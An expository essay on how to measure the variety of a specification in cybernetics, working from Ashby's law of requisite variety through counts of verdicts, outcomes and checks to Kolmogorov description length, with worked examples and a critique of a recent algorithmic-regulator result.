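# How to measure the variety of a specification: description length, distinctions drawn, or effort of application

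## Ashby's variety and the place of the goal in his law

Cybernetics is the study of control and communication in machines and living things. Its best-known result, the law of requisite variety, states a limit on how well a regulator can work. A regulator is anything that holds something steady against disturbance, such as a thermostat, a helmsman, or the mechanisms that keep blood at its proper temperature. In *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, the psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby (1956) measured regulators by their variety, roughly the number of different things they can do, and proved that a regulator with too little variety must let some of the disturbance through.

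A regulator also needs a goal, which somebody has to state. The statement can be very short. "Keep the bath between 36 and 37 degrees" takes one line, yet it determines whether anything that could happen to the bath's temperature in a year is right or wrong. Such a statement could be said to have little variety because it is short, or a great deal because it rules out so much. One could measure its length, the distinctions it draws, how severely it selects, or the work of applying it correctly, and these measures can give very different answers. The question matters to anyone who has to direct something with more variety than they have, including, on one argument, people who try to control AI systems. This section begins with what Ashby counted and what he left out.

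### Variety as a count

Ashby measures the variety of a set by counting its distinguishable elements. The row of letters c, b, c, a, c, c, a, b, c, b, b, a has twelve members but only three different letters, so its variety is three. The count depends on the observer. Two semaphore arms with eight positions each make 64 combinations, but someone too far away to tell one arm from the other can distinguish only 36.

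Variety can also mean the logarithm of that number to base 2, measured in bits. A pack of 52 cards has a variety of 5.7 bits, because 2 to the power 5.7 is about 52. Two possibilities make 1 bit. A set whose members are all alike has a variety of one by the plain count and zero in bits. Logarithms are useful because they turn multiplication into addition. In one exercise, a farmer can tell eight breeds of chick apart but cannot sex them, while his wife can sex them but knows nothing of breeds. Eight breeds are 3 bits and two sexes are 1 bit, so the couple together can sort chicks into 16 classes, or 4 bits.

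Variety in this sense belongs to sets, not to single things. In another exercise, Ashby asks which set is meant when someone speaks of the variety of a pamphlet that takes ten minutes to read aloud. His answer is the set of all possible English pamphlets that take ten minutes to read. What a message conveys also depends on the set it was chosen from. Two soldiers are prisoners in different countries, and each soldier's wife receives the message "I am well". One country lets its prisoner choose between being well, slightly ill and seriously ill. The other allows only "I am well", whatever the prisoner's health. The first wife learns something about her husband's condition, while the second learns only that hers is alive. So anyone who wants to assign a variety to one rule or instruction must first say which set it came from.

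### The law and its proof

Ashby derives the law from a game between two players, D (for disturbance) and R (for regulator). D picks a row of a table. R sees the row and then picks a column. The letter where the row and column meet is the outcome, and R is trying to get an a.

| D plays | R plays α | R plays β | R plays γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | b | a | c |
| 2 | a | c | b |
| 3 | c | b | a |

R can win every time, by answering 1 with β, 2 with α and 3 with γ. If R has only α, the outcomes over many games are b, a and c, as many as D has moves. If R has α and β, it can get an a against 1 and 2 but must accept a b or a c against 3, so two outcomes occur. R needs all three moves to hold the outcome to a single letter.

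This is no accident of the letters chosen. In the table no column contains the same outcome twice, and the proof needs nothing more than that. Let R mark one outcome in each row, trying to mark as few different ones as possible. Suppose the mark in the first row falls on an a. R can mark another a further down only in a different column, because the first column has no second a to offer. Any one outcome can therefore collect at most one mark per column. With r rows and c columns there are r marks to place, no outcome can take more than c of them, and so R must use at least r/c different outcomes. In logarithms the division becomes a subtraction:

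V(O) ≥ V(D) − V(R)

Here V(O) is the variety of the outcomes, V(D) that of the disturbances and V(R) that of the regulator's moves, all in bits. In the small table, D has 1.58 bits. An R with two moves has 1 bit, so the outcomes cannot fall below 0.58 bits. That bound equals one and a half outcomes, but the number of outcomes must be whole, so the table has two, or 1 bit.

The inequality sets a lower bound on the number of outcomes, but R cannot always reach it. Ashby's table for the general proof has nine rows and three columns, so the bound is three outcomes. Working through the table by hand shows that R cannot get below five, because two of the rows share no outcome with any other row and the remaining seven need three between them.

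Ashby says that his law owes nothing to experiment. It is a statement about which arrangements are possible in a rectangular table, so nobody will refute it by inventing a better machine, just as no machine could arrange three objects in a square.

The same result holds when some disturbances are more frequent than others. Variety is then measured by entropy, H, the average uncertainty in bits given those frequencies. H(R|D) is the uncertainty that remains about R's move when D's is known, and E is the outcome. The condition on the columns becomes H(E|R) ≥ H(D|R), which means that with R's move fixed, the outcome is at least as uncertain as the disturbance. The result follows from this condition by algebra.

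H(D) + H(R|D) = H(R) + H(D|R) ≤ H(R) + H(E|R) = H(R,E) ≤ H(R) + H(E)

Hence H(E) ≥ H(D) + H(R|D) − H(R). When D's move fully determines R's, H(R|D) is zero, which gives the entropy form of the earlier inequality, H(E) ≥ H(D) − H(R).

Regulation is often easier in real environments than in the small table, because some disturbances die out without any help. A tortoise's shell, for example, makes many different bites and knocks largely harmless. In the table, this corresponds to outcomes that repeat within a column. If each outcome occurs k times in a column, the floor on outcome variety drops by a further log k. Another of Ashby's tables has five rows and four columns, and one column gives the outcome a against four of D's five moves. R can then secure a against all five with two moves, one for those four and another for the fifth.

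A regulator has to match the variety that would otherwise get through to the outcome, less whatever variety in the outcome is tolerable. People often quote the law in a stronger form, that a regulator must have at least as much variety as the disturbances it faces. *The Law of Requisite Variety*, a Principia Cybernetica Web reference page by Francis Heylighen and Cliff Joslyn, points out that this stronger form is false in general because it leaves out buffering. Their counterexample is a bacterium, which copes with a quite complex environment using only two actions, increasing or decreasing the rate of its random movements.

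The law can also be stated in terms of channels. R can respond only to what reaches it, so its capacity as a regulator cannot exceed its capacity as a channel of communication. In one exercise, a general faces ten enemy divisions, each able to manoeuvre with a variety of a million bits a day, or ten million in all. Ten signallers bring the general intelligence, each sending 60 letters a minute for eight hours a day at 2 bits a letter. Together they send 576,000 bits a day, about a seventeenth of what complete regulation would need. The general can dictate orders at 500 bits a minute for twelve hours, or 360,000 bits a day. Neither the calculation for intelligence nor the one for orders includes what the general is trying to achieve.

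### The goal as something given

The law does not specify which outcomes are good. In the small table, R could hold the outcome at b in every game. The variety of the outcomes would then be one, the lowest possible, and R would lose every time. Ashby recognized the distinction, writing that a thermostat has to keep the temperature within close limits and that those limits have to be the ones somebody wants. The law concerns only the first requirement, so under it a bath that stays at 80 degrees in all weather is as well regulated as one that stays at 36.5.

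For the second requirement, Ashby uses the set η (eta). It contains the good states of what he calls the essential variables, the quantities whose values decide whether an organism lives or a factory runs properly. All other states are bad. He allows that a finer grading may sometimes be needed but says it makes no difference in principle. For the water bath, η is the range from 36 to 37 degrees. For an automatic pilot, it is the set of positions in which yaw, pitch and roll all stay within certain limits. For a mouse that has met a cat, it is the set of states in which one would still call it a living mouse.

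Ashby sets aside the question of where η comes from. At the start of the book's twelfth chapter, he says that the essential variables and η "must be given before all else". He takes the goal as already fixed by outside considerations and deals only with how to reach it. The problem of regulation is then to find a regulator R that keeps the outcome inside η, given the essential variables, η, the disturbances and the table (the environment, which turns a disturbance and a response into an outcome).

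A larger η makes the regulator's job easier. If η contains m outcomes, R has to reduce the variety of the outcomes only to log m, so on a table without repeats it needs at least V(D) − log m bits rather than V(D). Ashby mentions lowering standards as one way, a somewhat trivial one, of making an impossible regulation possible. But the inequality has no term for the work of specifying which m outcomes are in η. Ten outcomes contribute the same log 10 whether anyone could describe them in three words or they have nothing in common.

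Ashby's theory does not count the work of specifying a goal, even when the goal is complicated. A thermostat's goal might be to keep the temperature usually between 36 and 37 degrees and, if something displaces it by 10 degrees, to return it to that range within a minute. Ashby deals with such goals by letting the outcome have several components, with a separate requirement on each, and the rest of the theory stays the same. For a railway signalman handling several trains at once, he says η will certainly include "no collision" and will probably include other things as well. On a real railway, somebody has to work out what those other things are and write them down, which takes a rule book.

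Ashby still took the goal as given in his later paper with Conant on what makes a regulator good. Their example is a hunter shooting at a bird. They write G for the set of events in which the shot hits the bird, and call R a good regulator if and only if, whatever the disturbance, R's action and the rest of the system together produce an event in G.

None of this is a fault in a theory of regulation, which has to take something as given. But the law as it stands does not specify how much variety a person needs to set a goal.

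### A controller who chooses the target

The choice of a goal appears as a quantity only in Ashby's section on control. There he adds to the game a controller, C, who chooses the target outcome and whom R must obey. R now needs to know both D's move and C's target before it moves. In the small table, if D plays 1, R must answer with β when the target is a, with α when it is b and with γ when it is c. If C calls for a, b, a, c, c, a in succession, the outcomes follow that sequence whatever D does. C can have complete control because R is a perfect regulator.

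Three exercises give figures for this arrangement. C is to send its choices through to the outcome at 20 bits a second, while D supplies disturbance at 5 bits a second. The environment absorbs part of that disturbance, so the outcome would vary at 2 bits a second if R were held constant. The task is to find how much each channel must carry for C to have complete control.

The channel from D to R must carry 2 bits a second. Of the 5 bits a second coming from D, 3 would never have reached the outcome, so R needs only enough information to cancel the other 2. The channel from C to R must carry 20 bits a second, because C can affect the outcome only through R. The goal and the disturbance therefore have separate channels, each with its own required capacity. Doubling the disturbance would not change the 20 bits a second needed from C to R. If the controller never changed the target, that requirement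 would fall to zero, but the channel from D to R would still need to carry 2 bits a second.

The third exercise concerns the capacity of the channel from R to the environment. The sum of the two incoming rates, 22 bits a second, is a safe figure, though some tables need less. In the small table, R receives nine combinations of target and disturbance (3.2 bits) but has only three moves (1.6 bits), because the same move can achieve different targets against different disturbances. For example, β gives a against 1, c against 2 and b against 3. With a table built on that pattern, 20 bits a second would be enough for the outgoing channel. The two incoming channels would still need 2 and 20 bits a second.

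This gives a measure of the information needed to specify a goal. Twenty bits a second lets C pick one target out of about a million every second. Each target is a single outcome with a name R already understands, so C can say "a" without being misunderstood. People who set goals are seldom in that position. They usually want any one of a large set of outcomes and have no agreed name for the set, so they have to describe it to somebody.

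### Criteria and the people who read them

Another of Ashby's exercises, which he set for a different purpose, shows what a description involves. A butler knows only that the dinner guest will be Mr. A, who drinks sherry or wine; Mrs. B, who drinks gin or brandy; or Mr. C, who drinks red wine, brandy or sherry. The cellar holds whisky, gin and sherry. Ashby asks whether the butler can find something acceptable whoever comes. The butler can, by serving sherry to either man or gin to Mrs. B.

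Suppose now that the host had left the instruction "Give the guest something they will drink." Three possible guests and three available drinks make an outcome space of nine possible outcomes. The instruction is a criterion, or specification, which means a rule that returns a verdict on each outcome, in this case pass or fail. Three outcomes pass (Mr. A with sherry, Mrs. B with gin, Mr. C with sherry) and six fail. The criterion divides the outcome space into two cells, each holding the outcomes that receive the same verdict. This division is called a partition. A fussier host might want to distinguish the guest's favourite drink from one the guest would merely put up with. That would take three verdicts, and the partition could then have three cells.

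The instruction is seven words long and doesn't mention gin. The butler uses knowledge of what these people drink to reach nine verdicts from it. The butler is acting as the interpreter, which is whatever turns the text of a criterion into verdicts. A court or a machine can also be an interpreter. A butler who had never heard of Mrs. B could not tell from the same seven words whether gin passed.

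When a goal is put into words and interpreted, there are also two sets of outcomes, where Ashby had only one. The acceptable set, η, contains the outcomes the host really wants to allow, and the other set contains the outcomes that pass the criterion. If Mr. C's doctor has forbidden alcohol and the host would not want to go against the doctor, then the outcome in which Mr. C has a glass of sherry passes the criterion but is not acceptable. This cannot happen in Ashby's theory, because the regulator receives η itself rather than a description of it.

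The overseer, meaning the person or group who writes the criterion, also has a limited capacity to choose, check and respond. Suppose one of the orders the general gives that day in the earlier exercise is "no enemy division may cross the river". The order has 31 letters, which take up 62 bits in the signallers' code, out of a daily allowance of 360,000. The ten divisions have ten million bits' worth of manoeuvres open to them, and for every combination of these the order determines whether the day ends in success or failure. The variety of the order could be 62 bits, 1 bit because there are only two verdicts, or some much larger figure that reflects everything it sorts. If it is 62 bits, an overseer of very modest capacity can set the goal for almost anything, and the law of requisite variety constrains only whoever has to carry it out. If it grows with the number of cases the order has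 to sort correctly, the overseer may run out of capacity while still writing the goal, before any regulation has begun.

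## Which set a criterion's variety is counted over

Variety is a property of a set, and a single criterion is only one member of a set. "The variety of this specification" is therefore incomplete, like "the distance of Birmingham", until the set is named. One person can give the general's order a variety of 62 bits and another can give it 1 bit without disagreeing, because the first has counted the 31-letter messages that the signallers' code allows and the second has counted the verdicts that the order can lead to.

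### A number that belongs to the set

Before defining variety, Ashby warns against statements that are true of a set but make no sense when applied to its members. In a village of 100 men, 82 are married. The fraction 0.82 describes the village and can't be found by examining any one man. If he moves to another village, the figure may change even though he hasn't. Similarly, twenty million women may have thirty million children, an average of one and a half each, though no woman has one and a half children.

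Variety works the same way, and the difference between what the two prisoners' wives learned from "I am well" can be measured in bits. Ashby notes that each country's set of messages also includes the possibility of no message. One wife's message therefore came from a set of four, which has a variety of 2 bits, and the other's came from a set of two, which has a variety of 1 bit. Someone who saw only one of the messages could not tell which figure applied to it.

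Another of his prisoners is about to receive a cup of coffee from his wife, who wants him to know whether a confederate has been caught. The couple may have agreed on a code that the warder doesn't know. Sugar or a spoon might be the signal, so the warder adds plenty of sugar, tells the prisoner he has done so, and takes the spoon away. Tea might also be a signal, but the canteen serves only coffee at that hour. The warder stops the message without breaking the code. A sweet coffee without a spoon might have carried news before he intervened, but it carries none now that nothing else could arrive.

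The same can happen to a criterion. Suppose the law requires every lease in one town to include the clause "no tenant may smoke in the building". A tenant there learns nothing about the landlord from the clause, since the landlord could not have left it out. In the next town, where landlords choose their own terms, the clause does tell the tenant something about the landlord, even though it forbids the same conduct in both towns.

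### The penny stamp

Ashby measures design in the same way. Designing a machine reduces the machines that might have resulted to one, and the quantity of design is the size of that reduction in bits. He says this quantity applies to the communication between the designer and the machine, not to a machine taken alone, because "the measure exists only over the set of possibilities".

In one exercise, Ashby describes the design of a penny stamp both as 15,000 half-tone dots, each at any one of 10 intensities, and as the form Her Majesty selected from three put before her. He asks for the quantity of design under each description and why the two quantities differ. One dot takes log₂ 10, or 3.32 bits, so 15,000 dots take about 49,800 bits. A choice among three designs takes log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits. The larger figure is more than 31,000 times the smaller.

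Both are right. Ashby recommends imagining that the whole design has to be sent by telephone. If the printer has only a blank grid, somebody must read out 15,000 intensities, which takes 49,800 bits. If the printer already has three finished plates, somebody at the Palace need only say "the second". The printed stamp is identical in both cases. In the second case, the artists who drew the designs supplied nearly all of the 49,800 bits, which reached the printer with the plates.

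Neither figure measures how elaborate the stamp looks. A square on the same grid with every dot the same grey also takes 49,800 bits by the dot count, as long as every other pattern was possible.

Smaller changes to the set also change the count. In a neighbouring exercise, a designer has to fix three resistances in an electrical machine. The designer must supply 8.4 bits if each resistance can take one of seven stock values from 10 to 100 ohms, and 19.5 bits if each can take any whole number of ohms in that range. The count differs even if the designer chooses 10, 22 and 47 ohms in both cases and so builds the same machine.

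A further exercise has three resistors in parallel, each of 10, 20 or 30 ohms. They can be chosen in 27 ways but give only 10 different total resistances, because their order makes no difference. The variety is 4.8 bits if we count the choices and 3.3 bits if we count the resulting circuits. Specifications have the same ambiguity. The butler's host could have written "Don't give the guest anything they won't drink", and all nine verdicts would have been the same. The two wordings are two instructions if we count texts, but one if we count criteria.

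### Four things to count

If a set of cars includes 10 ages, 8 horse-powers and 12 colours, it has a variety of 3.3 bits in age, 3.0 in horse-power and 3.6 in colour, and up to 9.9 bits in whole cars. Ashby warns that people will get confused unless they identify each of these varieties separately. A criterion involves at least four sets to distinguish.

One possible set is all the criteria the author could have issued. Counting these shows how much a reader learns from receiving this criterion rather than another, and so how much capacity the channel from author to reader needs. Ashby counts design this way, and what the chosen item goes on to do does not affect the figure. In his example, choosing between two machines that move from state to state by chance takes 1 bit. One of them moves to any of its three states with equal probability, so it produces 1.58 bits at every step while it runs.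 He points out that the information needed to select a machine and the information the machine produces are different quantities.

One can also count the verdicts, which is the same as counting the cells of the partition. This gives the most that anyone can learn about an outcome from its verdict. With pass and fail it is 1 bit, however complicated the process of reaching the verdict. In another exercise, the level of a hormone in an animal's blood, high or low, determines whether the animal goes through a courtship ritual. The molecule and the ritual may both be very complicated, but Ashby gives the answer as 1 bit, since the only messages are "courting" and "not-courting". Likewise, a building inspector who applies a thousand-page code but can only approve or refuse sends the builder 1 bit.

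Counting outcomes requires two sets, those possible before the criterion came into force and those left afterwards. The drop in variety from the first to the second is how much the criterion restricts what can happen. Ashby calls such a drop a constraint and defines it as a relation between two sets. For example, a British traffic light has three lamps, each lit or unlit, which could make eight combinations. The actual sequence uses four, so the constraint is 1 bit, which can't be calculated from those four combinations alone.

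Finally, variety can be counted over the states that a checker must tell apart to return the right verdict. This count indicates what the checker must be able to see or find out. It can be much larger than the number of verdicts, because a checker often reaches one verdict through many observations. The rule "arm A must never be higher than arm B" is short and has only two verdicts, but the distant observer of the semaphore could not apply it because it depends on a difference that this observer cannot see.

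### Ten men in a rank

Ashby illustrates slight and severe constraints with two orders to soldiers about to form a single rank: no man may stand next to a man with the same birthday, and no man may stand to the left of a taller man. He gives no figures, so suppose there are ten men, all of different heights, and exactly two of them share a birthday. Ten men can stand in 10 × 9 × 8 × … × 1 = 3,628,800 arrangements, which is 21.8 bits.

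The height order allows only one arrangement, tallest to shortest from left to right, so it removes all 21.8 bits. The birthday order concerns only two of the men. They could occupy any of 45 pairs of places, 9 of which are adjacent, so they stand together in one fifth of all arrangements. The other four fifths satisfy the birthday order, so it removes log₂ (5/4), or 0.32 bits.

| | "No man stands to the left of a taller man" | "No man stands next to one who shares his birthday" |
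|---|---|---|
| Length in words | 10 | 10 |
| Length in letters | 32 | 40 |
| Length at 2 bits a letter | 64 bits | 80 bits |
| Possible verdicts | 2 (1 bit) | 2 (1 bit) |
| Arrangements before the order | 3,628,800 (21.8 bits) | 3,628,800 (21.8 bits) |
| Arrangements that pass | 1 (0 bits) | 2,903,040 (21.5 bits) |
| Variety removed | 21.8 bits | 0.32 bits |

The height order is slightly shorter and removes 68 times as many bits. Both orders have the same number of verdicts, but a measure that also accounted for how often each verdict occurs would distinguish them.

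The table omits the number of orders the officer could have given, because that depends on the officer. Giving either of these two orders takes 1 bit if they are the only ones available, and about 10 bits if they come from a drill book of a thousand. The resulting ranks are the same in both cases.

How much variety an order removes also depends on the squad. With twenty men of different heights, two of whom share a birthday, the height order removes 61.1 bits and the birthday order 0.15. The first figure has nearly tripled and the second has more than halved, though the text of both orders is the same. If all the men were the same height, the height order would remove nothing.

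### Whether one of these sets is the natural one

Naming the set matters, though it may look pedantic, because each of the four has a good claim to be the obvious one. By contrast, when people give the distance to a town without saying where from, listeners assume they mean from here.

Part of an overseer's capacity is the ability to choose and send instructions, which favours counting the criteria that the overseer could have issued. Ashby did this with the controller who chose targets at 20 bits a second. This looks like the right set for measuring how much of the writer's capacity a specification uses, but hardly anyone can list its members. A drill book contains a definite number of orders, but a parent or a legislature has no such book, and the author and the reader may disagree about what else the author might have written. The measure also gives zero to any order that an officer was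 bound to give, even one that fixes the place of every man in the rank, which will seem perverse to someone concerned with the rank.

Of the four, only the number of verdicts can be determined from the criterion alone. Each order provides for a pass and a fail, whoever the officer, squad and sergeant are. This number therefore has the best claim to be called the criterion's own variety. But it is nearly useless for comparing criteria, because most rules have two verdicts or a handful. The smoking clause and the thousand-page building code both come out at 1 bit, regardless of how hard each is to write.

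For anyone interested in regulation, the drop in outcomes is perhaps the best count to use, because the law of requisite variety concerns how many outcomes still occur, and people usually issue a criterion to exclude some of them. It is also the only count in the table that shows how different the two orders are. One drawback is that the figure depends on what would have happened without the order. If a squad has drilled for so long that the men always fall in by height, the height order removes nothing. Another drawback is that the figure doesn't depend on which outcomes remain. "Left" could mean the men's own left or the left of an officer facing them. The two readings produce mirror-image ranks, but each removes 21.8 bits, so the figure is the same even if the officer gets the wrong rank.

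One reason to count what a checker must tell apart is that a specification nobody can apply has no effect. Checking the height order by comparing neighbours takes nine comparisons, each with two possible results. The sergeant may therefore see any of 512 patterns, or 9 bits, and only one passes. The birthday order removes only a third of a bit, but a sergeant who starts with no information and collects every man's birthday has to record ten dates, each one of 366, which takes 85 bits. A sergeant who already knows which two men share a birthday only needs to see whether they are standing together, which takes 1 bit. Since the count can fall from 85 bits to 1 while the order stays the same, it depends at least as much on the sergeant as on the order.

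So none of these counts is the default. An overseer with little capacity has reason to care about at least three of them, because choosing an order, restricting the rank and checking the result are separate jobs, and an order that is low on one count can be high on another. Anyone who claims that a specification has too little variety for its task has to say which count is too small, since the claim may be true of only one.

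Length is an awkward case for this argument because it seems to belong to the single text. Anyone can count the 32 letters of the height order without knowing what else the officer might have ordered. Length also separates the two stamps, which the dot count could not, since "every dot at intensity 5" fully describes the grey square and a portrait would need a longer description. But converting the 32 letters to 64 bits depends on the signallers' code, which was designed for a whole set of messages.

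## Description length: what the length of a criterion measures

Length is a reasonable measure of a specification because whatever an author contributes has to reach the reader in a message, and the length of that message limits how much the author can contribute. This is a better reason for measuring length than the common complaint that a contract or statute is complicated, which often just means that it is long.

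### What a designer sends

Ashby wanted one account of design that would cover genes forming a heart, a mechanic making a bicycle, a manager laying out a factory and a mathematician programming a computer. In each case many results were possible at first, and something narrowed them to one. An embryo might grow an earthworm's heart, a frog's or a man's, and the genes determine which. Ashby therefore treats design as communication from the maker to the thing made, so he recommends imagining that the designer sends the design by telephone. If the designer can convey the whole design in k bits, the designer has supplied k bits, and anything more in the finished machine came from another source.

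The measure does not depend on how hard the designer worked. A buyer picks one of three radios in a shop, an engineer hesitates between three circuits before choosing one, and the owner of a radio with three built-in circuits switches to one of them. Ashby treats these as the same selection, which takes 1.58 bits, even though the engineer may have spent a month on it and the owner a second.

We can also select a regulator this way. R's winning rule in the small table is one of 27 possible rules for answering three disturbances with three moves, so selecting it takes log₂ 27, or about 4.75 bits.

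There are 2ᵏ strings of k binary digits, so a k-bit message can pick out one of at most 2ᵏ criteria. Allowing shorter messages as well doesn't raise this limit if the reader has to recognize the end of a message without a further signal. No message can then be the beginning of another, because a reader who had received the shorter one would not know whether to stop. A code with this property is called a prefix code. In such a code, a message of l bits uses up the share 2⁻ˡ of longer strings that begin with it, and the shares cannot add up to more than 1. Each message of k bits or fewer uses up a share of at least 2⁻ᵏ, so there can be at most 2ᵏ of them.

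### The shortest description

Ashby's measure requires a list of alternatives, and the drafter of a statute seldom has one. In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff, Andrei Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin independently found a measure that applies to a single object. Kolmogorov wanted one because he thought the older theory worked well for a stream of congratulatory telegrams but could not see how to apply it to the information in a novel (quoted in Grünwald and Vitányi, *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity*, 2004).

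The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x, written K(x), is the length in bits of the shortest program that makes a fixed universal computer U print x and stop:

K(x) = min { length of p : U(p) = x }

A universal computer can imitate any other computer, and its programs here form a prefix code. For the grey square stamp, the program only needs the instruction "print a 5, 15,000 times". Writing the number 15,000 in a prefix code takes about 22 bits, and the rest of the program stays the same length regardless of the number of dots.

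Most patterns allow no such saving. There are at most 2ᵐ descriptions of m bits or fewer, so fewer than one pattern in a million has a description 20 or more bits shorter than the full 49,800 bits.

The reader often already has some useful information. The conditional complexity K(x|y) is the length of the shortest program that prints x when the computer also receives y, which does not count toward that length. Let x be the chosen stamp and y the three finished plates. The program then only has to identify the plate, which takes at most two bits, plus a constant for the instruction to print it.

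No program can compute K(x) for every x. If one existed, a short program could use it to search for the first string with a complexity above a million bits, and print that string. That short program would itself be a description of the string, far below a million bits, which is a contradiction. Anyone can get an upper bound on K(x) by compressing x, and may later find a better one, but there is no general way to show that the best description found so far is the shortest.

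### Changing the computer

K(x) depends on the computer. A programming language with a built-in command for drawing the Queen's head would make stamps cheap. The invariance theorem limits how much this matters. For any two universal computers U and V there is a constant c such that, for every string x,

|K_U(x) − K_V(x)| ≤ c

Grünwald and Vitányi sketch the proof with two programming languages, Lisp and Java. A compiler written in Lisp can turn any Java program into an equivalent Lisp program. That compiler followed by the shortest Java program for x is a Lisp program that prints x. The shortest Lisp program can therefore be longer than the shortest Java program by at most the length needed to include the compiler. (Grünwald and Vitányi allow twice the compiler's length, which leaves room to mark where it ends.) A compiler written in Java for Lisp programs gives the same result in the other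 direction. Neither compiler depends on x, so the same constant bounds the difference for every string.

The constant hardly matters for a string of a billion bits, so it is reasonable to call K a property of the string. But the compiler may be much longer than a 64-bit criterion, and then the theorem allows the ranking of two short criteria by length to change from one computer to another.

### Same meaning or same verdicts

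To apply K to a criterion, one has to decide whether the shorter version must preserve the criterion's meaning or only its verdicts. Preserving the meaning requires finding the shortest text with the same meaning, while preserving only the verdicts requires finding the shortest program that passes and fails the same outcomes. Grünwald and Vitányi define the complexity of a function in the second way, by the simplest program that computes it.

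Suppose the two men who share a birthday in the squad of ten are called Smith and Jones. "Smith and Jones stand apart" has 23 letters, against 40 for "No man stands next to one who shares his birthday". The two orders give the same verdict on all 3,628,800 arrangements, but they don't mean the same thing. If Jones leaves and his replacement shares a birthday with Green, their verdicts will differ. So the order that names Smith and Jones may be the shortest with these verdicts, but it doesn't have the same meaning as the birthday order and so can't be the shortest way to express it.

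The two ways of applying K can rank criteria differently. If a computer has only a numbered list of the ten men, a program that reproduces the verdicts of the birthday order must identify one pair out of 45, which takes 5.5 bits. A program for the height order must identify one arrangement out of 3,628,800, which takes up to 21.8 bits (fewer if the list is already ordered by height). Each program also needs a constant number of bits for the rest of its code. The height order therefore needs more information to reproduce its verdicts, even though its English text is shorter. If the computer also has a file of the men's heights and birthdays, the programs need only the constants.

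It can be very hard to find out that two criteria give the same verdicts. One example is the rule "Pass any positive whole numbers a, b, c and n for which n is greater than 2 and aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ." Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's last theorem in the 1990s showed that nothing passes, so the rule gives the same verdicts as "Fail everything." Mathematicians took more than 350 years to find this out. One can test a shorter program for a string by running it and checking its output, but for a function on infinitely many inputs, as Grünwald and Vitányi point out, one would have to compare infinitely many values.

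Only the verdicts matter for Ashby's η, because η is a set and has no wording. But an officer who doesn't know which men share a birthday can issue the 40-letter order but not the 23-letter one. The shorter version needs information that its author may not have, so it can be a poor guide to what the author could have written.

### Padding, rewording and a menu of two

People use "length" for the size of the text as written, the size of its shortest equivalent, and sometimes the logarithm of the number of alternatives the author really had. These measures differ even in simple cases. Suppose an officer chooses among 1,000 different orders in a drill book, one of which is the height order. One officer might add "It is hereby ordered, for the avoidance of any doubt whatsoever, that" at the front. Another might say "Fall in by height, tallest on the left", which gives the same verdicts. Or suppose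 a town council must adopt one of two model building codes, each with 1,000 pages of 2,000 letters. The table gives both kinds of text length at the signallers' 2 bits a letter, for a reader who knows English.

| Criterion | Text as written | Shortest equivalent | Alternatives, in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| "No man stands to the left of a taller man" | 64 bits | 60 bits or fewer | 10 |
| The same, with the pompous opening | 176 bits | 60 bits or fewer | 10 |
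| "Fall in by height, tallest on the left" | 60 bits | 60 bits or fewer | 10 |
| Building code, one of two | 4 million bits | 4 million bits or fewer | 1 |

Padding changes only the length as written. That length matters to whoever sends the text, since the pompous officer occupies the line for 176 bits, but it doesn't measure how finely the officer chose. Rewording also changes the length as written, and it can lower the known bound on the shortest equivalent, as the 60-bit version does here. The shortest equivalent itself stays the same, because all three texts share it.

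The building code shows the widest gap because, as with the stamp, other people had already made nearly all the choices. Grünwald and Vitányi make the same point about a source that can send only two messages. Each message conveys at most 1 bit on average, but either one can have any Kolmogorov complexity.

They also give a theorem that relates the two measures. Let f(x) be the probability that the author issues x, and H the entropy of those probabilities. Then

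0 ≤ Σ f(x) K(x) − H ≤ K(f) + c

The average length of the shortest description, K, is never below the entropy, H, and exceeds it by at most the complexity of the probability distribution, f, plus a constant. For the council, H is 1 bit, while the average K could be in the millions. The theorem allows this because a description of f has to include both codes. If the reader already has both codes and their probabilities, the average conditional complexity falls to the entropy, give or take a constant. A long text can therefore express a small choice when the options are long, and the extra length is used to describe those options to the reader.

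A single message may be shorter than the logarithm of the number of possible orders. The officer could reserve a one-bit signal for the most common order in the drill book. But no other signal could then start with that bit, which rules out half of the possible signals, so the other 999 orders would need longer ones.

### Scoring a regulator by the complexity of its output

The theory of regulation has begun to use Kolmogorov complexity. Conant and Ashby compared regulators by the entropy of the outcomes, which requires probabilities. *The Algorithmic Regulator* (Ruffini, 2025) replaces entropy with the complexity of the regulated system's readout, such as a record of a room's temperature. It treats the system and the regulator as programs that exchange signals for a fixed number of steps. Let a be the complexity of the readout with the regulator on, and b its complexity with the regulator's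 output fixed at zero. The regulator is a good algorithmic regulator if the gap Δ = b − a is greater than zero.

Ruffini uses the gap to revisit Conant and Ashby's claim that every good regulator must be a model of the system it regulates. In his version, R contains a model of W if describing the two together takes fewer bits than describing them separately. The saving is their mutual information, M(W:R) = K(W) + K(R) − K(W,R). Before any observation, each program of length l gets a weight of 2⁻ˡ, so short explanations start with an advantage. The main result concerns the probability of a particular pair, given the readout and the value of b:

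P(W,R | x, b) ≤ C · 2^M(W:R) · 2^(−Δ)

C is a constant that depends on the computer. The proof takes a few lines of logarithms. Up to additive constants,

log P ≤ a − K(W,R) = a − K(W) − K(R) + M(W:R) ≤ a − b + M(W:R) = M(W:R) − Δ

The first step follows from the weights. The second inequality holds because K(R) is never negative and the complexity of W cannot be much less than b, since W prints a record of complexity b when run with the regulator off. If the regulator reduces the complexity from 1,000 bits to 100, a pair sharing 880 bits has a probability of at most C/2²⁰, about a millionth of C.

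The assumptions are fairly strong. The world and regulator are deterministic and closed, with no outside noise, they run for a fixed number of steps, and each is the shortest program of its kind. The readout must not already be simple when the regulator is off. Since K can't be computed, Ruffini suggests estimating it by using the same ordinary compression program for both runs. He also accepts that two unrelated programs may produce a simple record by chance, so the result is probabilistic.

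The inequality holds for one pair at a time, but Ruffini also claims that all pairs whose mutual information falls k bits short of Δ have a combined probability of order 2⁻ᵏ. This does not follow, because there can be very many such pairs. For example, a world might print a patternless N-bit record when the regulator sends only zeros, and print only zeros when the regulator sends a 1. A regulator that always sends 1s shares almost no information with this world. There are about 2ᴺ such worlds, one for each record, and each has a weight proportional to 2⁻ᴺ. Their combined probability therefore doesn't shrink as the gap grows, so a large gap is evidence against any particular pair with little mutual information, but not against all such pairs together.

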